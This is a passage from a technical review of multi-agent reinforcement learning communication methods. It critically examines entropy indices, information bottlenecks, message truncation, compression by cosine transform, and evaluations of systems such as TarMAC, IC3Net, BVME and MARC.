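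The same question applies to a recent alternative to learned gates. In *When to Communicate*, Kaman (2026) criticises IC3Net's gate because the rate at which agents send fluctuates during training. Kaman instead has each agent turn its hidden state into a probability distribution over eight categories, its "belief", and two agents communicate only if the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their beliefs exceeds a threshold. On a 20 × 20 search task, the best of four thresholds raised success from 31% to 42%, but on a 10 × 10 grid IC3Net took fewer steps on average at every threshold. At the lowest threshold, the sending rate on the larger grid fluctuated more than IC3Net's. The comparison is also weak because Kaman's IC3Net needed 75.3 steps on the larger grid, while Singh's group had reported 52.4 for the same grid and number of agents. Computing the divergence also requires the other agent's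 latest belief. The agents must therefore exchange those eight numbers at every step, so the rule can hold back only part of the traffic.

*Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization* (2026) combines gates, which reduce the number of messages, with short codes, which reduce the size of each message. When its gate is open, an agent sends the index of one of 16 stored vectors, which takes 4 bits. Each agent tracks its bandwidth use by counting its messages.

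### An index of message entropy

Zhang, Zhong and Yu (2026), in *Learning Multi-Agent Communication Protocol*, want to know how efficiently agents communicate, and propose a number to measure it. They trained five systems on the easy 7 × 7 junction with five cars: CommNet, TarMAC, IC3Net, and two that learn which agents should be connected, MAGIC and GA-Comm. Their information entropy efficiency index is

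$$\Phi = \frac{H}{S},$$

where $S$ is the success rate and $H$ the average entropy of the messages. A lower index is supposed to mean a more compact protocol. They also added a version of it to the training loss, so that agents would learn to lower it.

Everything depends on what $H$ measures. For a message with components $m_1, m_2, \dots$, Zhang and colleagues divide the size of each component by the total and treat the results as probabilities:

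$$p_k = \frac{|m_k|}{\sum_r |m_r|}, \qquad H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k.$$

This is the entropy formula applied to a single message. It measures how evenly the message's size is spread over its components. The entropy in information theory, which limits how much a message can convey, measures how much messages vary from one situation to another. The two can differ in either direction:

| What the sender transmits | Index's entropy | Information it can carry |
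|---|---|---|
| Always (5, 0, 0, …, 0) | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| (x, 0, 0, …, 0), with x one of 256 positive values | 0 bits | 8 bits |
| Always 64 ones | 6 bits | 0 bits |
| 64 entries, each +1 or −1 | 6 bits | 64 bits |

The index doesn't account for signs or anything that happens between one message and the next. A team that always sent the message in the first row would get the best possible score, zero, if it succeeded even occasionally. In experiments by Das's group, cars at this junction succeeded 85% of the time without any communication.

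A concentrated message could use less bandwidth if the sender dropped its small components. Zhang's agents sent every component and about as many messages as before, so the extra loss term saved no bandwidth. TarMAC's agents sent 958,000 messages per epoch without the index and 965,000 with it.

The training objective also differs from the index. Instead of $H/S$, the loss contains $H(1 - 0.5S)$, multiplied by a weight that the program recomputes to keep the whole term at 1% of the original loss. If the program treats this weight as a constant when it computes gradients, the factor $1 - 0.5S$ in the weight cancels the same factor in the term, leaving a penalty on $H$ alone, whatever the success rate. When the weight reaches its upper limit, the factors no longer cancel, and the penalty is weakest when the cars succeed most often, although the stated aim was to press harder for efficiency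 once performance was good.

Success rates still rose for four of the five systems, all with one round of messages. The last two columns give the approximate entropy, calculated by multiplying the published index by the success rate.

| System | Success, without | Success, with | Entropy, without | Entropy, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommNet | 0.74 | 0.90 | 5.6 | 5.0 |
| TarMAC | 0.76 | 0.96 | 5.9 | 6.6 |
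| MAGIC | 0.89 | 1.00 | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| IC3Net | 0.85 | 0.98 | 4.8 | 5.1 |
| GA-Comm | 0.94 | 0.94 | 4.9 | 4.9 |

TarMAC's index improved from 7.71 to 6.86 only because the cars succeeded more often. Its messages apparently became less concentrated, although the penalty is meant to concentrate them. IC3Net's entropy also rose slightly. In these two systems, at least, the benefit therefore can't come simply from more compact messages.

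The penalty probably did improve TarMAC's success. Its best result in each of three runs averaged 0.789 without the penalty and 0.983 with it, and the runs differed little. CommNet's results varied too much (a standard deviation of 0.29 without the penalty) to tell from three runs whether it improved. Zhang's group suggest that the penalty narrows the search for a protocol and makes gradients less noisy, but they did not compare it with other penalties that might steady training in the same way.

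CommNet and TarMAC also started low. Without the extra penalty term they scored 0.74 and 0.76, worse than the cars without communication in Das's experiments. Even with the term, TarMAC did not reach the 99.9% that Das's group reported for one round on a junction of the same size. The rewards were not identical, since Zhang's group describe a penalty of 1 per collision and none for waiting, but most likely the extra term fixed part of a training problem. Without the term, a second round of messages raised CommNet to 0.999 and TarMAC to 0.995 but doubled the traffic. A team trained in the same way without a channel would have shown how much these scores depend on communication.

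### Do the weights show who influenced whom?

Attention weights are easy to display, and Das's group present them as a way to see which agent is communicating with which. In the search for coloured shapes, an agent looking for blue began to attend to a teammate just as the teammate crossed a blue patch, and the agent later reached that patch. At the hard junction, cars attended most to cars between the first and second crossings. The number of cars that received a weight above 0.1 was positively correlated with the number on the grid (correlation 0.49).

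An attention weight shows how a receiver mixed its messages, but not how much each message affected its action. Suppose a car gives a weight of 0.9 to a message with the value 0 and 0.1 to a message with the value 10. The weighted sum is 1, and all of it comes from the message with the smaller weight. This is plausible because most of CommNet's messages were close to zero. Even a message that contributes a lot to the sum may not change the action, since the car might have braked anyway.

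The causal measure from the matrix games avoids these problems. To apply it to TarMAC, one would replace a car's signature and value with those from another real situation and check whether the receiver still brakes. Das's group did not report such a test.

Influence is not the same as usefulness either. Zuo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MUTE*, give the example of an agent that would have chosen the right action by itself, but receives a misleading message and chooses a bad one. The message has a strong influence and does harm. They therefore measure the value of a message by its effect on the critic's estimate of future reward:

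$$\Delta Q_i = Q(\tau, a) - Q(\tau, \tilde a).$$

Here $\tau$ is what the agents have seen and done, $a$ the actions they take with all messages, and $\tilde a$ the actions they would take if agent $i$'s message were missing. Zuo and colleagues first train a team with unlimited communication. They then gradually suppress the messages with low values, while an extra loss term keeps the agents' behaviour close to the original. This cut traffic by 80% to 90% with about the same performance as other leading methods. No messages were missing during the initial training, so the values have some of the same weakness as tests that silence a channel.

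Zuo's group uses attention only in a network that learns to predict the value of each message quickly, because computing the values exactly would take too long. Attention suits this task because a message's value depends on the other messages. If two cars send the same warning, removing either one changes nothing, so each seems worthless, but removing both could cause a collision. The group argues that its training keeps one of the two. A softmax would give both messages the same weight, which does not show that one of them is unnecessary.

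## Inspection robots: ordering a message so that its first part suffices

Zhang's entropy index could be low for messages that carry a lot of information and high for messages that carry none. The variational information bottleneck, a training method, does limit the information in a message. But it doesn't control where in the message the information sits, and some links deliver only the first part. If only the first eight of 32 numbers get through, they need to be the most important ones.

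### Charging for information

An information bottleneck is a training objective that rewards useful messages and penalizes each bit of information they carry. The amount of information is hard to compute, so *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) replaced it with an upper bound that a neural network can train on. *Learning Efficient Multi-agent Communication* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to agents' messages in a system called IMAC.

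IMAC's sender does not have one fixed message for each situation. Its network takes the input $h$ (what the agent sees and has received) and computes a mean and a variance for every number in the message. The sender then draws each number at random from the Gaussian distribution with that mean and variance. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[Q] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_h\!\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(m \mid h)\,\|\,z(m)\big)\right],$$

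where $Q$ is the critic's estimate of future reward, $\pi(m \mid h)$ is the distribution from which the sender draws its message, and $\beta$ is the price. The prior $z(m)$ is a fixed Gaussian that does not depend on the input, so a sender that always draws from the prior pays nothing and conveys nothing.

The charge limits information because of an identity. If $p(m)$ is the distribution of messages over all situations, then

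$$\mathbb{E}_h\!\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(m \mid h)\,\|\,z(m)\big)\right] = I(H; M) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(m)\,\|\,z(m)\big).$$

The last term is never negative, so the charge is at least as large as the mutual information between the sender's input and its message.

For a single number with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the charge is $\tfrac12(\sigma^2 + \mu^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2)$ nats. Suppose an observer has to tell its partner whether the goal lies north or south, which are equally likely, and uses a mean of 1 for north and −1 for south:

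| Means | Standard deviation | Charge (bits) | Information conveyed (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in both cases | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and −1 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| 1 and −1 | 1/3 | 1.67 | 0.99 |
| 1 and −1 | 1/30 | 4.91 | 1.00 |

Reducing the noise's standard deviation from 1/3 to 1/30 triples the penalty but conveys almost nothing more. The sender therefore does best to leave as much noise in its message as the receiver can tolerate.

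Wang and colleagues also connect the penalty to bandwidth. A noiseless link with a bandwidth of $B$ hertz and $K$ signal levels carries at most $2B\log_2 K$ bits per second, and no code can send messages in fewer bits, on average, than their entropy. They conclude that a narrow link requires low-entropy messages, and they choose the prior's width to suit the link.

But a message's entropy includes the sender's own random noise. If a sender ignores its input, draws a number from the prior and rounds it to the nearest 0.1, the message still has about 5.4 bits of entropy. The penalty limits how much the receiver can learn, but the radio may have to carry far more bits than that. The shared random offset that Kapoor and colleagues used avoids this waste because the receiver already knows the noise.

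*Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization* shows how large the difference can be. Four agents searched a grid for targets, with eight runs per method:

| Method | Success rate | Bits per episode |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | 13.8% | 0 |
| Bottleneck alone | 28.8% | 2,616 |
| Whole observations | 35.2% | 2,800 |
| Bottleneck, gates and 4-bit codes | 38.8% | 800 |

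The bottleneck alone saved only 7% of the bits compared with sending everything. The large saving came from the gates and the codes.

In IMAC's experiments, agents had to spread out over landmarks without colliding. They learned best with a prior of variance 1. A narrower prior removed useful information, and a wider one let in redundant information that slowed learning. Wang and colleagues then simulated a low-bandwidth link by reducing the variance of trained agents' messages. This harmed agents trained with the bottleneck less than those trained without it.

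Wang and colleagues also ran a chase game in which predators from each method met prey from every method. IMAC's predators scored highest against four of the five kinds of prey. Against the prey of SchedNet, a method that selects which agents may send messages, TarMAC's predators scored 32.5 and IMAC's scored 22.7. Wang and colleagues nevertheless write that IMAC's predators beat all the others.

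### Two ways to put the important numbers first

AH-VIB, a system from September 2026, combines the bottleneck with an ordering of the message's contents. Three simulated robots have 200 steps to explore a 50 × 50 grid that contains three rectangular objects, each 6 by 4 cells. A robot's sensor covers an angle of 60 degrees and reaches eight cells. Its network receives a 17 × 17 patch of the map the robot has built so far, along with the robot's position and heading. The robot learns about its teammates only through messages.

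At every step, each robot broadcasts a message of 32 numbers. The channel delivers only the first part of each message, which is called prefix truncation. The fraction delivered is drawn at the start of each episode and averages 30%.

AH-VIB's first technique is to draw the message's numbers one after another, using attention to decide how much each earlier number should count in forming the next. The fifth number can then add to the first four, or correct the random noise in them. In a plain bottleneck such as IMAC's, the sender draws all 32 numbers at once, so several may repeat the same fact. No number in AH-VIB depends on a later one, because later numbers might never arrive. TarMAC's receivers used attention to weigh messages from different cars, whereas AH-VIB applies it within a single sender's message.

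A sequence could still leave the important facts until last. The second device is an extra loss that discourages this:

$$L_{\text{hier}} = \mathbb{E}_k\!\left[\max\big(0,\; \overline{Q}_{\text{full}} - Q_k\big)\right].$$

For each update, the program picks a random cut-off $k$. The critic estimates the team's future reward twice, once with whole messages ($Q_{\text{full}}$) and once with only the first $k$ numbers ($Q_k$). The loss is the amount by which the cut lowers the estimate, so estimates of 0.5 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.3. If the cut does not lower the estimate, the loss is zero. The bar over $Q_{\text{full}}$ means that the program treats it as a constant. Otherwise the agents could reduce the loss by making their whole messages worse.

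The robots' policies minimise $-Q_{\text{full}} + 0.001\,L_{\text{VIB}} + 0.05\,L_{\text{hier}}$, where $L_{\text{VIB}}$ is the information charge.

Training on this channel also encourages any sender, including one with a plain bottleneck, to put useful content early without an extra loss term, because later numbers arrive less often. With the fractions used in training, the eighth number arrives in about 65% of episodes, the sixteenth in 11% and the twenty-fourth in 0.2%.

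### What the robots' returns measure

The experimenters trained all methods on the same truncating channel, then tested them with fixed fractions of each message. When a quarter of the message arrived, AH-VIB's average return was −0.2 ± 0.5 (standard deviation across episodes), and the plain bottleneck's was −6.2 ± 21.6. AH-VIB also did best when only a tenth of the message, or three numbers, arrived. With three quarters or more, CommNet, the network that averages all messages, did slightly better than AH-VIB. When the whole message arrived, CommNet scored −0.1 ± 0.3 and AH-VIB −0.4 ± 2.2.

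The plain bottleneck scored about the same with a quarter of its message (−6.2) as with three quarters (−6.1), and worse with the whole message (−7.3). Its low returns therefore did not come from losing the ends of its messages, and something other than ordering must explain most of AH-VIB's lead over it.

The reward may explain what went wrong. A team earns 1/72 for each object cell it sees for the first time and a tiny bonus for each empty cell. At every step, it loses 0.5 for each pair of robots within three cells of each other. The robots can see only the outer cells of an object, 48 of the 72 in total, so a perfect inspection earns less than 0.7, and two robots that stay too close for two steps cancel all of it.

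A team whose robots stayed apart and scanned nothing would score about zero, better than any of the averages above, so the returns mostly measure whether the robots stayed apart. The plain bottleneck's −6.2 ± 21.6 is consistent with most episodes ending near zero and, in about one out of 13, two robots staying close together for some 160 of the 200 steps. To stay apart, robots mainly need to know where the others are. A position takes two numbers, so it could fit into even the shortest prefix. The task is therefore a weak test of whether the rest of the message is in a good order.

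AH-VIB's reported advantage is reliability. In all 10,000 resamples of the test episodes, its returns varied less than the plain bottleneck's at every fraction of the message. But each method had only three training runs, and resampling episodes cannot show how another run would turn out. A single bad run could account for most of the plain bottleneck's variation.

The results also do not show that attention helped. A variant called HVIB keeps the sequence and the extra loss but replaces attention with an ordinary small network. During training, it reached about the same final return as AH-VIB. The comparison at fixed fractions omits HVIB, so AH-VIB's lead there could come from the sequence, the loss or the attention.

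The variant does appear in a test on the landmark task, where AH-VIB had a lower information penalty per number than either HVIB or the plain bottleneck. The experimenters interpret this as a sign that its messages are more compact. A low penalty means that a message carries little information, but not necessarily that it left out only what the receiver did not need.

The channel is also simple in that it never loses or delays a whole message, it treats all robots alike, and the robots do not compete for airtime. The experimenters note that these omissions matter especially for underwater robots. Because ordinary digital links discard damaged packets, a usable prefix arrives only if the sender splits its message into several packets or stops sending early.

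### Shorter messages in StarCraft

A sender can also use a short message from the start. Duan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Bandwidth-constrained Variational Message Encoding for Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, cut messages to 5% of the length of an agent's observation and trained them with an information charge. They built their method, BVME, on GACG, an earlier system that learns which agents should exchange messages. The table gives win rates over five runs on two StarCraft maps, where GACG's messages were six times as long:

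| Map | GACG, messages at 30% of observation | BVME, messages at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 3s5z | 0.868 | 0.916 |
| 8m_vs_9m | 0.788 | 0.841 |

The benefit of BVME depended on the number of connections between agents. When every agent could hear every other, adding BVME at a message length of 5% left the win rate on the first map at 0.86 and raised it from 0.80 to 0.82 on the second. Duan and colleagues suggest that agents with many partners can get what they need by combining several poor messages. BVME also lost its advantage on the second map at lengths of 10% to 15%, where GACG learned slightly faster.

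When the receiver got the mean of the sender's distribution during training instead of a random draw, win rates fell from 0.88 to 0.82 on the first map and from 0.80 to 0.72 on the second. Without the random draw, the sender can evade the penalty by keeping its noise at the prior's level and encoding information in tiny differences between means. These differences add almost nothing to the penalty, and a receiver that gets the exact mean can still read them. Duan and colleagues suggest instead that the sender shrinks its noise to zero to reduce the penalty, but that cannot be right, because the penalty grows without limit as the noise disappears.

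After training, however, BVME's agents do send the means, so the penalty no longer limits how much a message conveys, just as DIAL's noise applied only during training. The bandwidth saving comes from sending fewer numbers, and the penalty is better understood as a training aid that makes those few numbers useful.

The same group tested BVME again in a follow-up, and the results were mixed. Duan, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Information-Bottleneck Coordination Graphs for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, report these averages over five runs, with QMIX as the method without messages:

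| Test | QMIX | GACG | BVME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3s5z, win rate | 0.897 ± 0.062 | 0.897 ± 0.020 | 0.896 ± 0.033 |
| MMM2, win rate | 0.386 ± 0.25 | 0.488 ± 0.33 | 0.755 ± 0.08 |
| Battle with 36 agents, return | 2.19 ± 0.37 | 1.63 ± 1.79 | 1.43 ± 1.85 |

BVME gained a lot on MMM2, a map where three types of unit have to work together. On 3s5z, where it had beaten GACG in the first paper, all three methods did equally well. In the 36-agent battle, BVME did worse than agents without messages.

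In that battle, and on the harder StarCraft maps with random teams, the sender's distribution collapsed to the prior within 200,000 to 300,000 training steps. The messages were then noise, and removing them changed the score by less than 0.01. A silencing test can mislead when the score drops, but an unchanged score is good evidence that the messages were useless. Changing the prior, introducing the information penalty more slowly and setting a minimum amount of information per number all failed to make the messages informative again. The proposed explanation is that each agent already saw enough on its own, since its observation in the battle had 338 numbers.

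The follow-up's own method, HIBCG, also learns which connections to keep, and allows denser connections within groups of agents than between them. It scored 2.74 in the same battle, ahead of QMIX's 2.19. The connections can affect an agent's action only through its messages, which had become noise. HIBCG's lead over QMIX must therefore come from something other than communication, perhaps the extra network's effect on training.

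### Scoring each number's importance

BVME fixes the length of a message before training, whereas *SANEmerg* (Xiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lets it vary after training. It learns an importance score $\kappa_d$ for each number $d$ in a message, and adds $\exp(\sum_d \kappa_d)$ to the training loss. A score stays high only if its number helps the task enough to justify the penalty. When bandwidth drops, the sender leaves out the numbers with the lowest scores, without retraining. This requires knowing the current bandwidth, whereas AH-VIB's sender can work without knowing where the channel will cut the message. If SANEmerg's sender transmitted its numbers in order of importance, a cut at any point would remove the least important ones.

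Xiao and colleagues tested the system on a prototype 5G network with two agents. One observed the traffic from a phone application, such as a game or a video call, and sent messages to the other, which allocated radio resources. SANEmerg reached an accuracy of about 96% at 250 bits per second. The baseline needed nearly 750 bits per second to reach its maximum of about 76%. It was trained with no limit on message size, so its training did not push it to learn a code for a narrow link.

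SANEmerg also uses an information penalty like IMAC's. Xiao and colleagues treat the penalty as a limit on computation, but it measures only information, and a network can do a lot of arithmetic to produce a single bit. Unlike the AH-VIB experimenters, they tested the importance scores and the penalty separately. As the agents got more computing power, the system with only the importance scores levelled off at the same accuracy as the baseline, and adding the penalty raised accuracy well above that level. The importance scores made it possible to shorten a message on demand, but the higher accuracy came mainly from the penalty.

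## MARC: attention, prediction and compression by cosine transform

SANEmerg learns which numbers a sender can leave out when bandwidth drops. *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* (Pina, De Silva and Artaud, 2026) introduces MARC (Multi-Agent Regularized Communication), which instead shortens messages with the cosine transform, a fixed formula long used to compress images and sound. MARC also uses attention to form messages and an extra training loss that makes agents predict what they will see next. It did better than earlier systems on most tasks, but the experiments don't show how much of the gain came from the attention and how much from the loss.

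### A message made from everyone's observations

In MARC, each agent $i$ first turns what it sees into a draft message $m'_i$, which gives the query. The agent's history of observations and actions, $\tau_i$, gives the key and the value:

$$q_i = W_Q\, m'_i, \qquad k_i = W_K\, \tau_i, \qquad v_i = W_V\, \tau_i.$$

The final message is a weighted average of all the agents' values,

$$m_i = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j,$$

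where the usual softmax turns the match between agent $i$'s query and agent $j$'s key into the weight $\alpha_{ij}$. Each agent then acts on its own history and the messages of all the others. If agent 1 puts a weight of 0.2 on its own value and 0.8 on agent 2's, most of what it sends to the team comes from agent 2's observations.

MARC's formula applies attention before communication, so agent $i$ needs its teammates' keys and values to compute $m_i$. These depend on things only the teammates have seen, so the agents must exchange some information before they can compute their messages. TarMAC avoids this problem because its receivers apply attention after the messages arrive. MASIA (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2023, *Efficient Communication via Self-supervised Information Aggregation*) also avoids it, because its agents broadcast their observations and combine what they receive.

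One solution is a central computer. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Communication* (2022) describes *Gated-ACML*, in which a coordinator collects messages, combines them and returns the result. But Pina and colleagues present communication as a way to do without a central unit. The other solution is for all agents to broadcast their keys and values first, then their messages.

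This matters for counting bandwidth. Canesse, Goupil and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Communication from Policy*, propose comparing systems by

$$\sigma \times k \times d,$$

where $\sigma$ is the share of the team that a message reaches, $k$ the number of rounds per step and $d$ the number of values in a message. MARC's messages have 10 numbers, so one broadcast to everyone counts as 10. With keys and values of 64 numbers each, the earlier exchange would add 128, for a total of 138. Shortening the final message from 10 numbers to 6 would then save only 3% of the traffic. The count also leaves out packet headers, delays, lost packets and competition for airtime, as Canesse and colleagues acknowledge.

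### Predicting the next observation

MARC's extra loss gives the messages a purpose besides earning reward. A recurrent network receives an agent's past observations and messages and predicts its observation $p$ steps later. In an episode of $T$ steps, the loss is the average squared error,

$$L_m = \frac{1}{T-p} \sum_{t=1}^{T-p} \left\| o_{t+p} - \hat o_{t+p} \right\|^2,$$

and the experiments use $p = 1$. MARC adds this to the ordinary Q-learning loss. At a traffic junction, for example, another car may be about to enter a driver's field of view. The driver's own past observations may give no sign of it, but a teammate's may, so a message that carries the other car's position makes the prediction more accurate.

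Pina and colleagues motivate the loss with a theorem. If $o$ is the next observation, $o^-$ the previous one and $m^-$ the previous message, then

$$H(o \mid o^-) \;\ge\; H(o \mid o^-, m^-).$$

This holds for every possible message, because extra information can never increase uncertainty on average. Suppose a doorway is equally likely to be open or blocked when the agent sees it at the next step, so the agent's uncertainty is 1 bit. A message that reveals the doorway's state reduces this to 0 bits, while a message chosen by coin toss leaves it at 1 bit, and both satisfy the theorem. If the message encodes only the agent's own previous observation, the two sides of the inequality are equal. Any reduction has to come from a teammate's observations or from earlier steps.

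Less uncertainty in principle also doesn't guarantee better learning. Guan's group trained cars that saw nothing around them, cars that saw the neighbouring cells and cars that saw the whole junction. Those that saw only the neighbouring cells learned best. The case for MARC's loss is therefore empirical.

A second theorem, meant to show that the loss does not disrupt Q-learning, bounds the final error in the estimated values by $G$, the largest possible prediction error. But the proof adds the prediction error to the learning target, where it acts like an extra reward at every step. With MARC's discount factor of 0.99, an extra reward of $G$ per step can raise the values by as much as $100G$. The program instead minimises the sum of two losses, so the theorem doesn't show whether training converges.

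### Results with full messages

Pina and colleagues added MARC to two methods that train a team by splitting its joint Q-value into one per agent. VDN adds the agents' values, while QMIX combines them with a learned function that never falls when one agent's value rises. They compared MARC with both methods without a channel, and with CommNet, TarMAC and MASIA. The StarCraft results were:

| Map | Battle | Result |
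|---|---|---|
| 3s_vs_5z | 3 units against 5 | MARC sped up QMIX but didn't help VDN |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 2 units against 64 | MARC greatly improved both, VDN most |
| MMM2 | 10 units against 12 | MARC clearly helped QMIX and helped VDN less |
| 1o2r_vs_4r | 3 units against 4; only one knows where the enemy is | QMIX with MARC did best, but no method won consistently |

In one game, four agents chased two moving prey on a 7 × 7 grid. The team earned 20 when at least two agents caught a prey together, and lost 2, 3 or 4, depending on the version, when an agent tried alone. An attempt has a positive expected reward only if the chance that a partner joins in exceeds 1 in 11 when the penalty is 2, or 1 in 6 when it is 4. Agents that are still exploring seldom coordinate, so a larger penalty can teach them to stay away from the prey before they learn to hunt together.

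Agents could manage without messages at the smallest penalty, but only MARC and CommNet succeeded at the two larger ones. Since CommNet only averages messages, a useful channel seems to have mattered more in this task than MARC's design.

MARC also earned substantially more reward than the other methods in Lumberjacks and in a traffic junction game with ten cars. In Lumberjacks, four agents had to fell 12 trees on an 8 × 8 grid. Each tree needed between one and four agents at once, and the agents lost 1 point per step and gained 10 per tree.

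Pina and colleagues present these results as learning curves and do not state how many training runs each curve averages, so the smaller differences are hard to judge. The baselines' settings may also partly explain their weak results. MASIA did badly on some tasks here, but Guan's group had reported that it beat earlier methods on several tasks, including traffic junctions and two StarCraft maps.

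Lowe and colleagues recommend comparing against teams that have no channel, and that comparison supports the view that the messages helped. But MARC differs from CommNet in both its attention and its loss, and no version combines MARC's loss with plain averaging. *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Under Constrained Communications* (2026) did compare attention with averaging in another system. On a hard StarCraft map, attention did better regardless of how many times the agents relayed messages. On another map, MMM2, attention did better when agents exchanged messages once, but averaging caught up when they could relay messages over many rounds.

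### What the loss did to the messages

Pina and colleagues trained QMIX with MARC on 2c_vs_64zg with and without the loss, and plotted the messages from one successful episode of each. Message values ranged from about −10 to 10 without the loss and from about −4 to 4 with it. The messages' differential entropy, a version of entropy for continuous quantities, was 2.065 for an agent without the loss and 1.279 and 1.293 for the two agents with it. They conclude that the loss makes messages more precise and less ambiguous.

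Shrinking the numbers would have the same effect, because differential entropy depends on scale. Multiplying every number by 0.4 lowers it by $\ln 2.5 \approx 0.92$ nats, or 1.32 bits, without removing any information. The measured drop was only about 0.8. As with Zhang's index, a lower score doesn't necessarily mean a better message. The test also omits win rates, so it doesn't show whether the loss helped the agents win.

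A system called BEPAL shows what such a test can reveal. Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Auxiliary Learning for Belief-based Multi-Agent Systems*, trained agents to predict their teammates' motion and future rewards, then removed each prediction in turn:

| Predictions in training | Football attack, success rate | Search with obstacles, average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Motion and rewards | 83.64% | 22.21 |
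| Motion only | 72.97% | 24.52 |
| Rewards only | 19.14% | 36.86 |
| None | 8.35% | 39.37 |

What the agents predicted made a large difference. However, BEPAL's predictions train the agent's whole memory, which also serves as its message, so the gain may come from better memory as well as better communication. BEPAL also needs a central program to supply the teammates' true motion and rewards during training, whereas a MARC agent sees the correct answer one step later. *M2I2* (2025) and MASIA likewise train on information about the whole team. Both reconstruct the full state of the game, and M2I2 also predicts everyone's actions.

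Pina and colleagues also examined messages in a game where two agents must pass through a corridor that fits only one. They used t-SNE, which places similar vectors close together, to plot the messages from six steps of one successful episode in two dimensions. Each agent's message differed at each step, and one agent waited while the other crossed. They see this as evidence that each message has a meaning tied to the situation. But the messages are computed from observations that change as the agents move, so they would probably differ even if neither agent used them. A better test would be to replace one agent's message with one from another step and check whether its partner still waits.

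### Compression by cosine transform

The discrete cosine transform rewrites a list of numbers as a mixture of waves. For a message with the numbers $x_1, \dots, x_C$, the coefficients $c_0, \dots, c_{C-1}$ are

$$c_k = \sum_{j=1}^{C} 2x_j \cos\frac{k\pi\,(j-\tfrac12)}{C}.$$

The first coefficient is proportional to the average, the second measures a gradual change from one end to the other, and later ones measure faster ups and downs. The sender transmits only some of the coefficients. The receiver sets the missing ones to zero and inverts the formula:

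$$x_j = \frac{c_0}{2C} + \sum_{k=1}^{C-1} \frac{c_k}{C} \cos\frac{k\pi\,(j-\tfrac12)}{C}.$$

Keeping the first two of four coefficients works very well for one message and badly for another:

| | Smooth message | Jagged message |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (4, 3, 2, 1) | (1, −1, 1, −1) |
| All four coefficients | 20, 6.31, 0, 0.45 | 0, 2.16, 0, 5.23 |
| Received after keeping two | (3.96, 3.10, 1.90, 1.04) | (0.5, 0.2, −0.2, −0.5) |
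| Share of squared size lost | 0.1% | 85% |
| Share lost by sending just the first two numbers | 17% | 50% |

The transform works well for photographs because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, but neighbouring numbers in a learned message may be unrelated. Reordering the jagged message as (1, 1, −1, −1) would reduce the loss from 85% to 15%, although the receiver could use the numbers equally well in either order. For ten unrelated numbers of similar size, keeping six coefficients preserves about 60% of the squared size on average, which is no better than sending six of the numbers.

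MARC's agents trained with the compression in place, so the sender could learn to put its information into the coefficients that are sent. Gradients pass through the transform because it is a fixed linear operation. But a sender could also learn to output six numbers directly. Pina and colleagues chose the transform partly because it leaves the networks' sizes unchanged, and they did not compare it with messages that were short from the start. Canesse's group found only a small loss of performance when they cut learned messages from 64 numbers to as few as one, though on different tasks and with a different system. The transform reduces only how many numbers an agent sends, while *Learning what to say and how precisely* also lets agents learn how many bits each number needs.

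Performance fell as compression increased, but the agents still learned. In one of the two scenarios tested, VDN with compressed messages performed much better than VDN without a communication channel. The length of the compressed messages is unclear because the paper describes compression in two ways. In the description of the settings, 40% compression leaves 6 of 10 numbers, but the figure captions describe compression *to* 40% of the original size, which would leave 4. At the 80% setting, the sender would transmit 2 numbers on the first reading and 8 on the second.

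Pina and colleagues noticed that messages had a smaller range when agents trained with 40% compression, and suggest that the agents learned to send more specific messages. However, they plotted the messages after decompression, and dropping coefficients can only reduce a message's total squared size. Compression alone shrinks the range of the jagged message in the table from ±1 to ±0.5.

### What "lossy channel" means

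*Robust and Efficient Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* separates three problems: altered messages, delays and limited bandwidth. MARC's experiments test only the third. Pina and colleagues introduce the transform as a way to study messages that are "lost, or dropped", but the "lossy channel" in their experiments is the compression. It removes the same coefficients from every message, and the rest arrive unaltered and on time. The experiments include no random noise, erased numbers or missing packets, so they don't support the "robust" in the MARC paper's title in the sense used earlier for noisy channels.

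Robustness to compression may not carry over to random loss, because the inverse transform spreads damage to any coefficient over the whole message. If the smooth message (4, 3, 2, 1) loses its first coefficient, the receiver gets (1.5, 0.5, −0.5, −1.5), with every number too low by 2.5. If the sender had transmitted the four numbers directly and one had been lost, the other three would have arrived intact.

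## Two bits between two robots: learned messages against designed ones

Most of the experiments so far compared learned protocols with each other or with no communication, which does not show how well agents could do with the same channel. One way to find out is to write a sender by hand, give it the same number of bits, and see how much better it does.

*Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* compared a designed sender with a learned one, but the designed one sent much longer messages. Two agents on a grid had to reach two different goals, and each saw only nearby cells. The learned sender had 1 bit per step. The designed one predicted its own next three steps and summarised the plan in eight symbols from an alphabet of eight, which takes 24 bits. On a 10 × 10 grid, agents with learned messages succeeded 30.8% of the time and agents with designed ones 99.9%. Giving the learned sender more bits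 did not help, as success stayed at 1% or below unless it sent a single symbol with two or three possible values.

Chauhan and Bera gave both senders the same budget.

### Three tasks with the same budget

In each simulated task, a hidden variable takes one of four equally likely values. One robot sees the value and can send a message 40 times a second. The other robot has to act on the value.

- **No physical link.** This is the four-sector task, and the ground vehicle has 4 seconds to reach the goal.
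- **A shared object.** Two robot arms grip a bar, held only by friction. They must lift it to 16 cm and bring it within 7 cm of one of four targets, and only one arm sees the target.
- **Rigid handles.** Two humanoid robots hold a box by fixed handles. They must raise it 14 cm and carry it to within 30 cm of the centre of one of four zones, and only one robot sees the zone.

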